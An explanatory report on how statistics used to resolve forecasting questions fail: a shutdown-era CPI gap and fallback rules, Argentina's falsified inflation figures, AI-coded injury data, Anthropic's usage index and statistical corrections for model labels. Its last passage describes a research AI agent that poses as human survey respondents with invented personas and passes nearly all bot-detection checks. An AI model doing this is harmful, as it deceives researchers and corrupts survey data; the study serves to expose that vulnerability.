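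To calculate November's index, the Bureau carried September's prices forward to fill in for October. For rents it used April's figures, because it visits each of six groups of homes every six months, and the group due in October had last been visited in April. The Bureau's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that carrying prices forward was the last resort in its existing procedure. Normally it estimates a missing price from similar items observed in the same month, but it had none for October. The Bureau acknowledges that this method may understate inflation when prices are rising. It considered the alternatives worse, partly because a last-minute change could have been "perceived as manipulating the data unscientifically". The explanation doesn't mention McEntarfer, but the Bureau had good reason to keep to its written method, since its head had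 been fired over alleged rigging three months earlier.

That choice affected the rent figures. Bureau staff later recalculated the index using four other methods of filling the gap. Published rent inflation over the 12 months to February 2026 was 2.68%, while the other methods gave between 2.93% and 3.23%. In April, interviewers returned to the homes they had missed in October, and every method then gave about 2.8%. So a question on whether rent inflation would be below 2.9% in February would have resolved Yes because of a shutdown that had ended three months earlier. A resolver checking the source at the time would have found a normal figure, published on schedule.

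The Census Bureau also missed two months of household spending data, which determine how much each product counts in the price index. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 Federal Government Shutdown Impact on Consumer Expenditure Surveys*, this affects the indexes for 2027. One panel of outside experts suggested ways to prepare for another shutdown. The agency could give households their spending diaries well in advance, with instructions to fill them in for a particular week, so that part of the record could survive even if the office was closed. Or it could buy credit card data.

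### Filling in the missing number

The US government owed money on the missing number. It sells inflation-linked bonds, known as TIPS, whose payments rise and fall with the consumer price index before seasonal adjustment. For decades, the bonds' terms have included a fallback rule for a month without an index. The formula takes the last published index and assumes that prices kept rising at the average monthly rate of the previous year:

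Missing index = last index × (last index / index 12 months before it)^(*n*/12)

Here *n* is the number of months since the last published index. The index was 315.301 in September 2024 and 324.800 in September 2025, so prices had risen 3.01% in a year. The twelfth root of 1.0301 is about 1.00248, and 324.800 × 1.00248 gives 325.604. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* gives the same figure and adds that the Treasury will not replace it for these payments even if the Bureau later reports an actual index.

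Inflation swaps, private contracts in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays actual inflation, use a different rule. They take the index for the same month a year earlier, which was 315.664 in October 2024, and raise it by the latest 12-month change, which gives about 325.174. The results differ because prices don't rise evenly through the year. The swap rule repeats the small rise of the previous October, while the Treasury's rule spreads a whole year's inflation equally over 12 months. The 0.13% difference amounts to $1.3 million on a contract worth $1 billion, and a swap used to offset a bond would no longer have matched it.

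There were other defensible figures too. One could leave September's index unchanged, as the Bureau did with its survey prices. Or one could wait for November's index, which was 324.122, and take the geometric mean of the two months on either side. The Bureau used that method when it needed October values for its seasonal adjustments. The choice affects the inflation rate that a forecasting question would use:

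| Method for October 2025 | Index | 12-month inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury's rule for bonds | 325.604 | 3.1% |
| Rule for inflation swaps | 325.174 | 3.0% |
| September's index unchanged | 324.800 | 2.9% |
| Geometric mean of September and November | 324.461 | 2.8% |

These differences are small for a bondholder, but each row produces a different winner in a prediction market that pays out according to the first decimal place.

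### How prediction markets settled

Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet with cryptocurrency, had a market on October inflation. Accrue's *October Inflation* lists it with five possible outcomes and $282,000 in bets. Under the rules, the market would resolve from the Bureau's October report once it was published. The rules gave the report's scheduled date but had no provision for the report never being published.

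The trading record suggests that the market resolved to 3.0%. Struct, a site that republishes Polymarket's data, shows the last trades in that outcome at 99.9 cents for a contract that pays a dollar, a price buyers would pay only if they considered the matter closed. For a companion market on monthly inflation, Orrery's *Will monthly inflation increase by 0.3% in October?* shows that outcome at 100 cents, and Orrery's *Will monthly inflation increase by 0.5% or more in October?* records a final No.

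Those winning numbers were the same as September's. Sheehan (2025) reports in *Last Week in Review* that annual inflation was 3.0% in September and 2.7% in November, and that the monthly rate for September was 0.3%. The markets seem to have reused the previous month's rates. If so, traders who expected no change won and those who expected inflation to slow in October lost, although nobody found out whether it had slowed. November's 2.7% doesn't prove that it had, because the carried-forward prices held that figure down.

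Kalshi, a US exchange for similar contracts, offered one on whether prices would rise by more than 0.2% in October. Barchart reported that traders put the chance at 44%. Reusing September's 0.3% rise would make the answer Yes. The Treasury's index is 0.25% above September's, which rounds to 0.2% and would make the answer No. However, that index isn't seasonally adjusted, unlike the usual monthly figure.

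One Manifold user created a market about the gap itself, *CPI data released for October 2025?*, which would resolve Yes if the Bureau released October data by the end of January 2026. The creator required at least some newly collected data, so interpolation alone wouldn't count. Traders gave a Yes resolution a 10% chance. But the Bureau gets the data for a few of its indexes from outside sources instead of surveys, and it later obtained most of that data. In December it published October values for some of those series. A careful reader could argue either way about whether that was a release of "the October 2025 CPI data", and the creator had reserved the right to decide.

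### Why the bond rule worked

The Treasury had an obvious conflict of interest in November 2025, because a lower index would have reduced the payments it owed. Any estimate it made for the occasion would have invited suspicion, but the old rule left it no discretion. When the rule was written, no one could have known whether borrowers or lenders would gain from it in 2025, and anyone could check the result from two published numbers. The result was also final, which matters when a payment is due. A forecasting platform has no payment to make and can often wait for better evidence.

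The rule let the Treasury pay its investors on time with a figure they could verify, but that figure may not have been accurate. November's index was lower than September's. The carried-forward prices explain some of that, but October's prices may well have risen less than the formula assumed. Over one month, the difference hardly matters, since the lowest figure in the table is only about 0.35% below the Treasury's.

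The formula could be badly wrong over a longer gap, because it keeps applying the last known trend. Suppose the Bureau had published nothing for two years after September 2025 and inflation had risen to 8% a year. The true index would have reached about 379, but the formula would have put it at about 345, and investors would have received 9% too little. Inflation calculated from the substitute figures would have stayed at a steady 3% a year.

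The same would happen with a question about AI and jobs. If the number of software developers were growing by 2% a year when the data stopped in 2028, and AI then eliminated 30% of their jobs by 2030, a rule like the Treasury's would record growth of about 4% over those two years. It would do the same if the number of jobs had doubled. Forecasters who knew this would extend the old trend instead of predicting what happens to developers after 2028. If the harm also caused the data to stop, the rule would use the old trend just when it had become least reliable.

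The formula also applies only when the index is missing. If the Bureau had published a false number for October, the Treasury would ordinarily have used it. The bonds' terms allow a substitute index if the Bureau fundamentally alters the existing one in a way that seriously harms investors, but the Treasury Secretary decides whether that has happened. The Secretary serves the president and heads the department that owes the money. Argentina's government also owed money on bonds linked to the inflation figures it distorted.

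## Argentina's inflation figures from 2007 to 2015

In early 2007, payments on about 40% of Argentina's debt rose with inflation, as did wages in all the major industries, according to *Argentine Peso Yields Surge on Inflation Manipulation Concern*, a news report from the time. That January, the government took control of INDEC, the national statistics institute, and fired the people who calculated the consumer price index. INDEC kept publishing inflation rates, but for at least the next four years they were half or less of what outside researchers measured. INDEC had become a captured agency, meaning a statistical office that alters its figures to suit those in power, and AI played no part in its capture.

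### The takeover

Inflation passed 12% in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to contain it. Guillermo Moreno, the domestic trade secretary, was the government's price watchdog. The prosecutors who later took him to trial describe nine months of harassment from outside INDEC, from April to December 2006, followed by a takeover from within (Luciani and Ipohorski Lenkiewicz, 2024, *Alegato Causa N° 5197/2007*). Cavallo (2021), an economist who built an independent price index for Argentina, notes that before the takeover the government tried to identify the retailers in INDEC's sample. With that information, it could have pressured only those shops and let prices rise everywhere else.

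The prosecutors list INDEC's running estimates of the price rise for January 2007, which were 1.5% in the first week and 2.1% in the second and third. After Beatriz Paglieri, an official close to Moreno, arrived at the institute, another reading for the third week gave 1.5%. By the fourth week Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the index, and Clyde Charré de Trabucchi, a director at INDEC, had lost their posts, and the estimate was 1.1%. Price rises can slow within a month, so these estimates alone don't prove manipulation. But GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA* reports Bevacqua's account that the government dismissed her for refusing to manipulate the data. Paglieri replaced her. Economists quoted in *Doubts on price data grow in Argentina* (2007) feared manipulation but expected no major effect on markets.

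La Nación reported two of the changes that critics found in the January index. Private health plans raised prices by 2% for members who accepted co-payments and by 20% for those who kept their existing plan, and INDEC counted only the 2%. In the recreation category, INDEC replaced a sample of prices with official prices without announcing the change. Witnesses at Moreno's trial described caps that the new managers had added to INDEC's software. By November 2007, between 13 and 19 employees had lost their jobs, depending on who was counting, according to GlobalCapital's *Argentine voters elected a new president last week*, and the staff union had gone on strike over the index.

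A criminal court convicted Moreno in August 2024 of abuse of authority and destroying or disabling public records. Cholila Online (2025) reports that an appeal court upheld his suspended three-year prison sentence and six-year ban from public office, which leaves the Supreme Court as his only remaining appeal. Prosecutors had also accused him of falsifying INDEC's monthly releases, but he wasn't convicted of that, and MercoPress' *Former CFK Trade Secretary handed down 3-yr sentence* (2024) quotes his claim that the courts had found INDEC's statistics correct. Anyone who wanted a criminal verdict before discarding the figures would have waited 17 years for one that didn't settle whether they were false.

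### Measuring prices from outside

INDEC put inflation for 2007 at 8.5%. LatinFinance (2008) reported that Goldman Sachs had estimated 16% to 20% from tax collection and supermarket sales. MercoPress' *Argentina's statistics reliability again on the spotlight* (2008) gave a figure of 22% from a group of ousted INDEC staff. The government replied that private estimates used small, unrepresentative samples, and the wide spread between the estimates made that reply easier to believe.

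Cavallo (2013) used a much larger sample in *Online and Official Price Indexes*. Every day from October 2007 to March 2011, software copied the price of every product listed on the website of Argentina's largest supermarket chain. It did the same for one supermarket each in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. The five retailers averaged about 20,750 products each.

Cavallo turned these prices into an index in three steps. The first was to calculate an average daily change for each category of goods:

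Category change = (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Each *r* is one product's price today divided by its price yesterday, and *n* is the number of products in the category. If one of three milks goes up by 6% and the other two stay the same, the category rises by about 2%. Multiplying the daily changes together then gave an index for each category. Finally, Cavallo averaged the category indexes using INDEC's own weights for how much households spend on each. (The Venezuelan data lacked categories, so there the index was a simple average of all price changes.)

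Online prices in Argentina rose by an average of 20.14% a year, compared with 8.38% for the official index of the same kinds of goods. Over the whole period, the online index more than doubled, while the official one rose by 35%.

The results from other countries make this convincing, because a general fault in the method should have shown up there too. In Chile, average inflation was 3.00% online and 3.19% in official data. In Venezuela, where prices were rising much faster, it was 27.43% online and 29.38% in official data. Cavallo also tried a second Argentine supermarket, which sold only online and to richer customers, and an index of 597 products that had been under price controls. Both showed inflation well above the official rate. A basket of 45 basic foods, matched to INDEC's list, rose by 91% online and 31% in the official version. The supermarket data covered less than half of the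 consumer price index by weight and left out rent and most other services, so 20% is not an estimate of all Argentine inflation. But the official figures that didn't match included INDEC's food prices.

The official rate still rose and fell with the online rate. When Cavallo built an index from only a third of each day's online inflation, it closely resembled INDEC's. Cavallo suspected that officials were changing the final totals, which only a handful of people saw, instead of thousands of separate prices. That is a guess, and the trial evidence about software caps suggests a messier process in 2007. The pattern matters more to a forecaster than the method. A question on whether inflation would fall in 2009, during a recession, would probably have resolved correctly from INDEC's data, but a question on whether it would exceed 15% would not have.

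False prices also spoiled other statistics, because statisticians use prices to calculate poverty and economic growth. Cavallo recalculated several of them:

| | Official figure | Recalculated with online prices |
|---|---|---|
| People in extreme poverty, early 2011 | 2.5% | 6.69% |
| People in poverty, early 2011 | 9.9% | 25.9% |
| Annual growth in real GDP, March 2011 | 10% | 0.5% |

The growth figure is the roughest because it applies supermarket prices to the whole economy. Even so, someone who distrusted the inflation figure and based their question on INDEC's poverty rate instead would have gained very little.

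The GDP deflator, a less well-known official measure of prices used to calculate real growth, was somewhat more accurate. It had moved closely with the official consumer price index until 2006. From 2007 it rose considerably faster than the index, though still more slowly than online prices. Cavallo explains that a deflator as low as the consumer index would have implied growth above 10% for several years, which the government couldn't have justified, and that few voters follow the deflator anyway. A gap between two series from the same office can therefore be a warning sign of manipulation, even without outside data.

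### Fines, legislators and the IMF

In February 2011 several economists who published their own inflation estimates received letters imposing large fines and threatening prison. The letters cited a law against misleading advertising, on the theory that a wrong inflation estimate could confuse shoppers. Amstat News' *Politics and Statistics Collide in Argentina* reports fines of up to $150,000, and Bevacqua was among those who had to pay. Most of the economists stopped publishing. Seven provinces, which relied on federal tax money, also announced they would stop publishing their own indexes.

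Appeal courts later annulled fines on at least six consultancies because the law didn't cover their studies, as El Cronista reported. One of the firms belonged to Jorge Todesca, who became head of INDEC after the government changed. His successor at INDEC, Marco Lavagna, had also been fined. Economists had withheld estimates in the meantime, and the rulings couldn't restore them.

Opposition legislators got around the fines by publishing an average of private firms' estimates, known as the "IPC Congreso", under the immunity that protects what members of Congress say in office. For 2014 it showed inflation of 38%, against INDEC's 23.9%. La Voz reports that Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, who was president that year, later used the 38% figure herself. Publishing this way protected the economists, but the average was hard for anyone else to check because the firms stayed anonymous. Foreign publishers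 had more freedom, and in February 2012 *The Economist* replaced INDEC's inflation rate with one from PriceStats, a company that grew out of Cavallo's project.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was slow to act. According to its *Press Release No. 16/497* (2016), it found in July 2011 that Argentina was breaching its obligations by supplying inaccurate data on prices and GDP. Anyone who relied on the IMF to say when INDEC's figures had become unreliable would have kept using them for four and a half years before that finding. In February 2013 the IMF (2013) issued a declaration of censure, which Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data* describes as the first against any member. Argentina's economy minister called the censure a "double standard". INDEC introduced a new national price index in 2014, as the IMF had demanded, but the 23.9% figure came from that index. The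 IMF lifted the censure in November 2016, after Argentina's government had changed.

INDEC still has a milder problem with the same index. According to a 2026 request for information in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house of Congress, inflation figures use a basket of goods fixed in 2004, although INDEC finished developing a replacement in March 2025. The economy minister denied rumours that the new index would have shown higher inflation for January 2026. Using an old basket doesn't make the figures false, but anyone writing a question about Argentine inflation now has to specify the index.

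### What the bonds paid

The government used the official index to calculate payments on inflation-linked bonds. In Cavallo's comparison of two supermarket indexes, a bond worth 100 pesos in October 2007 would have risen to 135 by March 2011 if it had followed the official index, and to more than 200 if it had followed the online one. One bondholder went to court, probably in the *Mariscotti* case that the prosecutors later had to discuss at Moreno's trial. El Cronista reported that two Argentine courts accepted INDEC's measurements. Cavallo doubts that saving money on bonds was the main motive, because the savings were tiny compared with the damage to the economy. Officials may have wanted to hide what they thought was a temporary rise in inflation, and then found it harder each year to admit that they had lied.

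Other investors held GDP-linked securities, which Argentina issued when it restructured about $94 billion of defaulted debt. These paid out for any year in which both real GDP and its growth rate exceeded the values set in a table. The terms used GDP "as published by INDEC", measured in 1993 prices unless INDEC changed the base year.

In March 2014 INDEC switched to 2004 prices. The IMF had been pressing for this because it thought the outdated method overstated GDP. In the new series the economy had grown by 2.93% in 2013. The table required 3.22%, so Argentina announced that it owed nothing for that year. Investors disagreed about how the table should have changed along with the base year, and four of them sued in London. The contract gave a formula:

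Adjusted requirement = table figure × (GDP in new prices / GDP in 1993 prices)

Argentina applied one fraction, calculated from 2012 data, to every year in the table, which left the required growth for 2013 at 3.22%. The investors said the fraction had to be recalculated for each year. Guillermo Nielsen, the former finance secretary who had led the restructuring, calculated that this would cut the requirement to about 1.38%, well below the 2.93% growth that INDEC reported. On the investors' reading, the new series cancels out of the comparison, so the result depends only on whether growth in 1993 prices exceeded 3.22%. Nielsen's figure implies that this growth was about 4.8%. INDEC had stopped publishing the 1993-price series before 2013 was complete.

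The High Court ruled for the investors in April 2023. The Court of Appeal's *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024) dismissed Argentina's appeal in June 2024, finding the wording of the formula clear. It added that Argentina had an implied duty to publish whatever data the contract needed, even if that meant maintaining an obsolete series until the securities expired. An earlier Court of Appeal ruling gives the sum as about €1.33 billion for all holders, plus €233 million in interest. The UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2024, as Bloomberg's *Argentina Rejected by UK Top Court in $1.5 Billion Bond Case* (2024) reported. The creditors claimed $337 million that Argentina had put up as collateral. But *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* (Maza, 2026) reports that talks over the judgment had yet to resume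 in June 2026 and that Argentina also faced new claims. In New York, other holders of GDP-linked securities lost at first instance because they hadn't met a procedural condition.

The investors won the London case on the series that the IMF considered inflated, so their win was not a victory over dishonest statistics. They had also accused Argentina of determining the 2013 figure in bad faith, but the trial judge didn't need to decide that. The Court of Appeal remarked that "true" GDP does not exist as a real-world concept, because every published figure depends on choices about what to count and which prices to use. The judges asked which published number the contract meant, much as a resolver does with a forecasting question.

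### What would have helped a forecasting question

Suppose someone in 2006 had asked whether Argentina's supermarket prices would rise by more than 15% a year, on average, between October 2007 and March 2011, and had named INDEC as the source. The question would have resolved No, although online price data show an average rise above 15%. A fallback rule for missing data would not have changed this, because INDEC published figures throughout the period. INDEC suspended its price index for a few months in 2016, after the capture had ended, while new managers rebuilt it. The rule would have let the false figures stand and replaced INDEC as the source only during the rebuilding.

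An integrity trigger based on the removal of the official in charge would have worked in Argentina, but the dismissal of the US commissioner of labor statistics in 2025 would have set it off wrongly. Naming an independent source would have been better, but Cavallo's index didn't exist in 2006, and several of the provincial indexes that did exist later disappeared under the same pressure. The question writer could have let the resolver choose an outside measure later, but that would have meant trusting the resolver's judgment.

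We can only infer whether outside measurement would work against an AI harm. Cavallo's method needed shops to post the prices people really paid on websites that software could read from abroad. If retailers used AI to offer each customer a different price, there would be no single price to copy. If they blocked automated visitors because AI companies were sending too many, researchers could lose access too. A genuine index would have less influence if AI-written articles promoted a dozen fake ones and newspapers no longer had the staff to tell them apart.

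Losing the comparison countries would probably do more damage. INDEC's capture did not affect Chile's statistics, so Cavallo could show that online prices matched a reliable official index there. AI could affect official statistics and online prices in many countries at once. The two might then disagree everywhere, with no good way to tell which was wrong, or agree because both were wrong in the same way.

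Prices would still be easier to reconstruct than most things a forecaster might ask about. Someone can record them in a supermarket, and old receipts are good evidence of what milk cost. A population's ability to tell true news from false in 2026 leaves no similar record, so a survey has to measure it at the time.

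## Statistics made with AI

The software that Cavallo used in Argentina copied supermarket prices without interpreting them. But much of the raw material for official statistics is text, which someone has to classify before it can be counted. Statistical offices increasingly use AI models for this. For some of the newest figures on AI and work, the company that sells the model also uses it to classify what customers do with it. A forecasting question that names such a figure as its source depends on the model's classifications, even if a human resolves it.

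### Injury reports at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

Every year the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects more than 200,000 descriptions of workplace injuries and illnesses from employers. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) gives the example of a sanitation worker who slipped while mopping a gym floor and fractured an arm. The Bureau codes each description by the worker's occupation, the type of injury, the part of the body, the event (here, a fall) and the object responsible (the floor), plus a second object if there is one.

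Before 2014, staff assigned all of these codes. According to Oh, a data scientist at the Bureau, this was slow and expensive, and two experts who coded the same descriptions agreed only about 70% of the time. The Bureau's first model was a logistic regression, which learns the codes that usually go with particular words. It had trouble with misspellings, such as "lansaper" for landscaper, and with context, since a man falling on a car and a car falling on a man involve the same words. The Bureau began using neural networks in 2018. Since 2021 it has used a language model that learned from general text before the Bureau trained it on injury reports.

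The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* shows how quickly the model took over:

| Survey year | Occupation | Type of injury | Part of body | Event | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 14% | 25% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 73% | 71% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 66% | 50% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 93% | 92% |
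| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 81% | 84% |

The Bureau doesn't explain the drop in 2020. Covid-19 may have produced many reports unlike those in the model's training data, and if staff took those over, the system worked as it should. Reports of new AI harms could also differ from the training data. If humanoid robots start injuring warehouse workers in 2028, a model trained on older reports might misclassify the injuries as involving conveyor belts or forklifts, and a question about robot injuries would resolve using a count that was too low.

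The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Note to Reviewer*, which describes a planned experiment, cites earlier research in which the computer's codes were as accurate as those of trained staff, and sometimes more accurate. That is a modest standard, because experts agree on only 70% of cases. One advantage of the model is that it treats the same description the same way in every region. But it also repeats its mistakes, whereas the mistakes of many different people partly cancel out.

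The case for using a model is still strong, because the Bureau has lost experienced staff. If a model codes routine reports, such as those about wet floors, the remaining staff have more time to pursue reports that employers haven't sent. The model doesn't fix falling response rates by itself, since it can't code reports the Bureau never receives.

The Bureau also introduced the model carefully. Oh says the Bureau first used the software only to review codes, then expanded its role over several years. It publishes the share of codes the model assigns, and people still handle the rest. In 2024, however, it could not yet share the trained model with outsiders, and Oh listed measuring any biases the model had picked up from internet text as future work.

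### Claude's account of how people use Claude

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the work people do with Claude. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's original method. Claude reads a conversation and decides whether it could involve an occupational task. If so, Claude chooses one of 12 broad groups of tasks, then a narrower group within it, and finally one of 19,530 specific tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations.

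Claude also labels how the user worked with it. In a "directive" conversation, for example, the user hands over a whole task with little discussion, while in "task iteration" the user and Claude refine something together. Anthropic groups five such patterns into two categories, "automation" and "augmentation".

The researchers checked 150 conversations by hand and judged 95% of the broad groups acceptable, but only 86% of the specific tasks. In a similar check of the five patterns, they agreed with 90.7% of Claude's labels. With 150 cases, that figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The conversations came from users who had sent Anthropic feedback, who may not be typical.

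*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why such errors matter for a forecasting question. The share of directive conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer service, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Automation was more common than augmentation in August (49% to 47%) but less common in November (45% to 52%). A question about which was more common would have had opposite answers three months apart.

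Between August and November, Anthropic also changed the model that assigns the labels, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Appel and colleagues mention this in a note and say that such changes usually have modest effects. They suggest that new product features may explain the return to augmentation, which is plausible, but even a modest effect from the model change could account for a few of the seven points by which directive use fell. Running both models on the same conversations would show how much the change contributed.

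That edition also introduced a measure of whether Claude completed its task, as judged by Claude. The success rate was 67% on Claude.ai and 49% for requests made through Anthropic's developer interface. The team tested its new measures mainly for "directional accuracy", meaning that a higher score should usually go with more of the thing measured, and warns against treating any of them as exact. They may be good enough to show that software tasks fail more often than personal ones, but they are not precise enough to resolve a question that depends on whether success passes 70%.

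Anthropic last updated the index's public dashboard on 26 June 2026. In that month's edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling, merged ordinary chats with those from Cowork, a product for longer tasks, and added a classifier for what each conversation produces. Continuous sampling makes the index much faster than official statistics. For example, conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May. But an author who wrote a question about the index in 2025 would now have to decide whether the new series counts as the same one. Anthropic expects accurate classification to "remain a moving target".

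### What outsiders can check

Anthropic publishes prompts and summary data from the index, so anyone can test the prompts on other conversations. But outsiders can't read the conversations behind the published figures, so they can't remeasure those figures the way Cavallo remeasured Argentina's inflation.

In 2026 Anthropic let three research groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, design their own studies, as described in its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. Each group wrote questions, Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received only the totals and descriptions of groups of similar answers. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations, but Claude decided which tasks were consequential.

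The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, but they were much less free to check the labels. Results depended on how they worded a question, and Anthropic concedes that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's data, because WildChat has more casual and creative chats. METR was able to test one measure better, by comparing Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks take with known times from an earlier study. The two were correlated.

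Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the company dropped one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading results. The appendix also warns that if a prompt asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. A researcher measuring overreliance on AI could easily make it look widespread by leaving out the option "nothing notable".

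Protecting users' privacy also limits the checks. Anthropic removes groups with too few users, and it plans to raise the minimum substantially. A higher minimum would make the data more likely to miss a new kind of harm that starts with a few hundred people. Anthropic also had outside experts audit the released data, but they looked for ways to identify users, not for wrong labels.

### Errors that follow AI adoption

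When a model miscodes broken arms, its errors have little to do with how many people use AI. If the errors stay about the same from year to year, the trend can still be right even if the level is wrong. In figures about AI, the model's errors can change as AI spreads, so the trend can be wrong too.

In the March 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations in three months, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Some students had been on winter break, and new, more casual users had joined. If Claude classifies coursework more accurately than personal chats, its overall error rate would have changed in those months even with the same classifier. The unit being counted also changed as programmers moved to Claude Code, which splits a job into many small requests that the index can count as separate tasks.

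A model's errors could create a false trend in a statistic. In an invented example, a statistical office uses a model to read layoff notices and decide whether AI was the cause. AI causes 7% of layoffs every year, and the model finds all of them. It also wrongly flags one in five of the notices that mention AI only in passing. As more companies use AI, those notices grow from 10% to 40% of the total. The recorded share of layoffs due to AI then rises from 9% to 15%, although neither the true share nor the model has changed.

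The office could also upgrade its model halfway through, which would make a real change hard to separate from a change of classifier, as in Anthropic's index. Agencies often revise their methods, but AI companies release new models every few months and retire old ones, so an office that relies on a commercial model may not be able to keep the old version running for comparison.

Anthropic also has an interest in the results. A high success rate helps it sell Claude. Its interest in automation figures is less clear, since evidence that AI can do people's jobs might attract investors and alarm legislators. No one has shown that the company has slanted a figure, and it has published unflattering ones, such as the 49% success rate. According to its own guidance, the descriptions Claude writes for outside researchers sometimes overstate safety problems, which does little to help the company. But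 a reader who suspected Anthropic of choosing the more convenient of two defensible prompts could not check.

### Correcting a model with a small human sample

If trusted people label a small random sample of cases, statisticians can use it to correct the model's labels on all the others. They call this a gold-standard sample. Survey statisticians have long used corrections of this kind. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the idea to machine learning and to many kinds of estimate, with margins of error that remain valid even if the model is poor. For a simple share, the rule is:

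Corrected share = model's share in all cases − (model's share in the sample − humans' share in the sample)

Suppose the model reads notices for a million layoffs and attributes 12% of the layoffs to AI. People then label a random sample of 1,000 of these layoffs. In this sample, the model attributes 13% to AI and the people attribute 8%. The model's figure is therefore about five points too high, and the corrected figure is 12% − 5% = 7%.

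The correction adjusts the humans' 8% because the model flagged 13% of the sample but only 12% of all layoffs. This difference suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many cases that look like AI layoffs.

How much the model helps depends on how often it disagrees with people about individual cases. If *m* is the model's label for a case (1 for AI, 0 for anything else), *h* is the human label, *N* is the number of all cases and *n* is the number in the sample, then:

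Variance of the corrected share ≈ Var(*m*) / *N* + Var(*m* − *h*) / *n*

With a million cases, the first term is tiny. Suppose that in the sample the model flagged 60 layoffs that people attributed to something else, and missed 10 that people attributed to AI. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected figure runs from 5.4% to 8.6%. With only the human labels, it would run from 6.3% to 9.7%, which is barely wider. The model's million labels therefore narrow the interval about as much as 90 more human labels would. If the model disagreed with people on only 2% of cases, with errors split equally in both directions, its labels would narrow the interval about as much as 2,700 more human labels.

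*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) improves on this by giving the model less weight when it is less informative. In the example, the best weight is about 0.53 instead of 1, which changes the estimate to 7.5%. The model is now worth about 740 extra human labels. A useless model would get a weight near zero, so an office would lose little by trying a model.

The sample has to be random and new for each version of the model. Suppose the old model overstated the share of AI layoffs by five percentage points, and its replacement overstates it by one. If the true share is still 7%, the new model's estimate is 8%. An office that kept subtracting five points would publish 3%, and readers would think the share had more than halved. An unrepresentative sample, such as one of users who sent feedback, could mislead in the same way.

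The correction is also only as accurate as the human labels. If companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the people labeling the notices believe them, the figure will be too high even if the correction works perfectly.

### When the labellers lean on the model

Suppose the people labelling the 1,000 notices can see the model's answers, or quietly paste the notices into the same model to save time. They still catch a few of its mistakes, but report 12% instead of 8%. The correction shrinks from five percentage points to one, and the office publishes 11%.

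In general, if the labellers copy a fraction *c* of the model's average error:

Published share = correct share + *c* × model's error

Here *c* is 0.8, which gives 7% + 0.8 × 5% = 11%.

The office can't see the problem in its own data, and the usual checks look better than before. Suppose the labellers reject 10 of the 130 cases that the model flagged and add none of their own. Agreement between people and model rises from 93% to 99%, and the confidence interval narrows to between 10.4% and 11.6%. That interval excludes both the correct figure of 7% and the 8% that the same people would have reported without help. A manager comparing the two sets of results would probably trust the AI-assisted set more.

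This can happen without anyone cheating. In *Note to Reviewer*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering showing its coders the model's suggestions, and wanted to know whether this would improve accuracy, save work or cut costs. Those aims are sensible for coding 200,000 injuries, but if the Bureau then measured the model's accuracy against codes from people who had seen its suggestions, it would partly be comparing the model with itself. The checks by Handa and colleagues have a milder version of this weakness, because the researchers judged labels that Claude had already assigned, and it is easier to accept a reasonable label than to arrive at the same one independently.

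An office can let staff use AI suggestions for everyday coding while a few people label the gold-standard sample without seeing the model's answers or having access to any AI tool. To measure how much suggestions influence people, the office could have one group label some cases with them and another group label the same cases without them. In the layoff example, the first group would report 12% and the second 8%, and the four-point gap would show that the first group was copying the suggestions. This only works if the second group doesn't use AI, which gets harder to guarantee as assistants are built into browsers and word processors.

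The Bureau also has many injury reports that people coded before it had a model. It could use those it has kept out of training to test whether new models or new staff still reach the same answers. This wouldn't test how well anyone would code an injury from a humanoid robot, so the Bureau would still need people who can read a new kind of report and decide for themselves what happened.

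## Surveys that AI agents can answer

Changes in trust, knowledge or wellbeing usually have to be measured with surveys, unlike workplace injuries. The question about telling true news from false needs one survey in 2026 and another in 2030. Many such surveys recruit participants online, and AI agents (programs that can operate a web browser on their own) can now fill them in. Researchers disagree about how many already do.

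### An artificial respondent

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) described an AI agent that poses as a survey participant. The agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and received a new persona for each survey, with a randomly chosen age, gender, race, education, income, state and party. It kept track of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent with them.

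Westwood tested the agent on 20 attention checks, which are questions researchers use to catch bots and careless people, 300 times each. The agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. A typical survey cost the agent's operator about $0.05 to complete, while a human participant might earn $1.50 for it.

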